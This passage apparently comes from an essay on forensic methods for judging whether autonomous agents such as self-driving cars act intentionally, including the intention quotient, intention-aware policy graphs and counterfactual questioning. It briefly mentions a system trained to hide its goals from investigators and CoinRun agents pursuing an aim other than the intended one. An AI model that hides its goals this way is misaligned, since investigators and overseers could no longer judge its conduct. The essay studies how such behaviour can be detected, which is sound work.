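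It is encouraging that the scores match the designs, but the researchers wrote both the first driver and the crash by hand, and the thesis calls the case study a "toy example". It describes the thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same drivers. Stopping as soon as the averages cross a threshold also gives a borderline driver several chances to cross one by luck.

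### Clumsy agents, random agents and other aims

Suppose a car is trying to hit a pedestrian but steers badly. It hits the pedestrian 20% of the time, while the most dangerous policy would do so 90% of the time and the safest 10% of the time. The car's quotient is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.13, which counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The quotient compares the car with all permitted policies, including those it lacks the skill to carry out, so a low score can reflect poor skill rather than a lack of intent.

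The intention quotient can also classify random behaviour as intentional. A coin-flipping mouse scores 0.5, which leads to no finding. But if nine of ten tunnels contain cheese, a mouse that picks a tunnel at random gets cheese 90% of the time. The scope is 1 because the mouse could have chosen the empty tunnel, so the quotient is 0.9, well above the threshold for intentional behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would be zero for this mouse, because that measure uses random choice as its baseline.

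An agent can also score high for an outcome it isn't aiming at, if its real aim leads through the same states. The CoinRun agents were heading for the end of the level. But they almost always reached the coin in their training levels, where many other policies would have missed it, so their quotient for the coin would have been close to 1. An investigator could discover the mistake by using counterfactual traces with the coin elsewhere, but would first have to think of moving it.

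Side effects cause a similar error. When the cheese is on the left, our mouse has a quotient of 0.8 for both getting the cheese and leaving footprints on the left. Adding a trace with the cheese on the right lowers the footprint quotient to 0.5. In the trolley problem, the bystander who pulls the lever has a quotient of 1 for both saving the five and killing the person on the side track. Ward and colleagues' test would distinguish these two outcomes. A high quotient is compatible with direct intent, oblique intent or neither.

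### What the agent knew

Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for uncertainty about an agent's knowledge by accepting quotients below 1, but they don't model its beliefs. They therefore claim only to find evidence of intentional behaviour. Leaving out beliefs matters most when an agent can't see something important. Policies in a Markov decision process can depend on the full state, so the best and worst drivers in the comparison may react to a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The scope can then be larger than what a car with ordinary cameras could have controlled.

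Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. It accelerates to 80 km/h in slow zones, and its score suggests that it is speeding on purpose, although it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this result, arguing that for other road users the faulty car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds intentionally. That is true in the slow zones, but the two cars may behave differently elsewhere. A car that speeds intentionally would probably also break a limit of 50, while the faulty car would obey it, so a wider range of counterfactuals could help to distinguish them.

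The thesis also suggests that negligence and recklessness produce middling quotients, because a reckless driver ignores the pedestrian while a malicious one waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable. The reckless driver's score of 0.53 fits this, but the coin-flipping mouse has a similar score of 0.5. Recklessness in law depends on knowing about a risk, which the quotient does not measure.

### When only recordings are available

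Computing the quotient requires the agent's policy and an accurate model of its surroundings. If the agent is a neural network, someone must first translate its relevant parts into a policy for that model. Inverse reinforcement learning might help reconstruct a policy from recorded behaviour, though according to the thesis, this method could give misleading results for a system trained to hide its goals.

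In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) work from partial observations instead. They describe each state in a few plain terms, such as "pedestrian nearby", and count how often each action and next state follows. The investigator then proposes possible aims and scores each one by the estimated probability that the agent will fulfil it.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied this to 830 recorded city drives, each about 20 seconds long. Using a threshold of 0.5, they attributed an intention to do something unsafe, such as ignoring a pedestrian or a stop sign, 6.2% of the time. But their score has no equivalent of scope of agency, so a car sliding on ice towards a barrier it can't avoid would score 1 for hitting it, even though its scope would be 0.

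Gaps in the recordings also affected the results. The data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. At night, the car never appeared to intend either to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one, possibly because there were no stop signs on the night drives.

### Choosing the outcome

None of these scores uses the reward that designers gave the system. If the designers rewarded a car for reaching the end of the street, a reward-based evaluation would measure how well it did that, and the opportunistic driver might score very well. An investigator can instead calculate a quotient for hitting pedestrians, or for any other outcome the model can represent, including one the designers never considered.

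The definition of the outcome needs as much scrutiny as a reward would. In the case study, a collision occurs when the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, this includes a car 50 metres down the road from the pedestrian if both are at the same position across its width. The intended word was presumably "and", but the definition would still include near misses.

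### What a court could conclude

An investigator who finds a high quotient and a large scope can tell a court that, in the situations examined, the car's policy made the collision nearly as likely as any permitted policy could have, and that other policies would have made it much less likely. This is evidence against a claim that nothing could have been done, if the scope was also large in the actual crash. A low quotient with a large scope is evidence against intention, but doesn't rule out a clumsy attempt.

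The quotient measures how close a policy comes to the most dangerous one, so a quotient of 0.86 does not mean there is an 86% probability that the car intended the collision. Cano Córdoba suggests matching the thresholds to the standard of proof, with stricter ones for criminal cases than for civil cases. But a standard of proof concerns how sure a court must be, which the quotient does not measure. If a civil court lowered the upper threshold to 0.5, the reckless driver would count as having hit the pedestrian intentionally, and more evidence would only make the court more confident in that mistake.

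Specific questions may be more informative than an average. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, describe a method that lets an investigator question a car's program about what it would have done in other circumstances. In their example, a car without right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they crash. Two questions separate three kinds of driver:

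| Driver | Might it have waited if the signal had been different? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Trying to cause crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

Judson and colleagues leave open whether a program can have intentions at all. They point out that courts can't replay a human defendant's thoughts either, so they decide whether the facts are consistent with acting on purpose. For a machine, a court would find that its *controller*, the person or company answerable for it, released a system that behaved as if it were trying to cause harm. What liability should follow is a question of law and policy. The controller may have built the car to stage crashes for insurance money, or may have failed to test it properly. The car's score would be the same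 in both cases, so a court would need other evidence, such as the company's design documents and test records, to determine which had happened.
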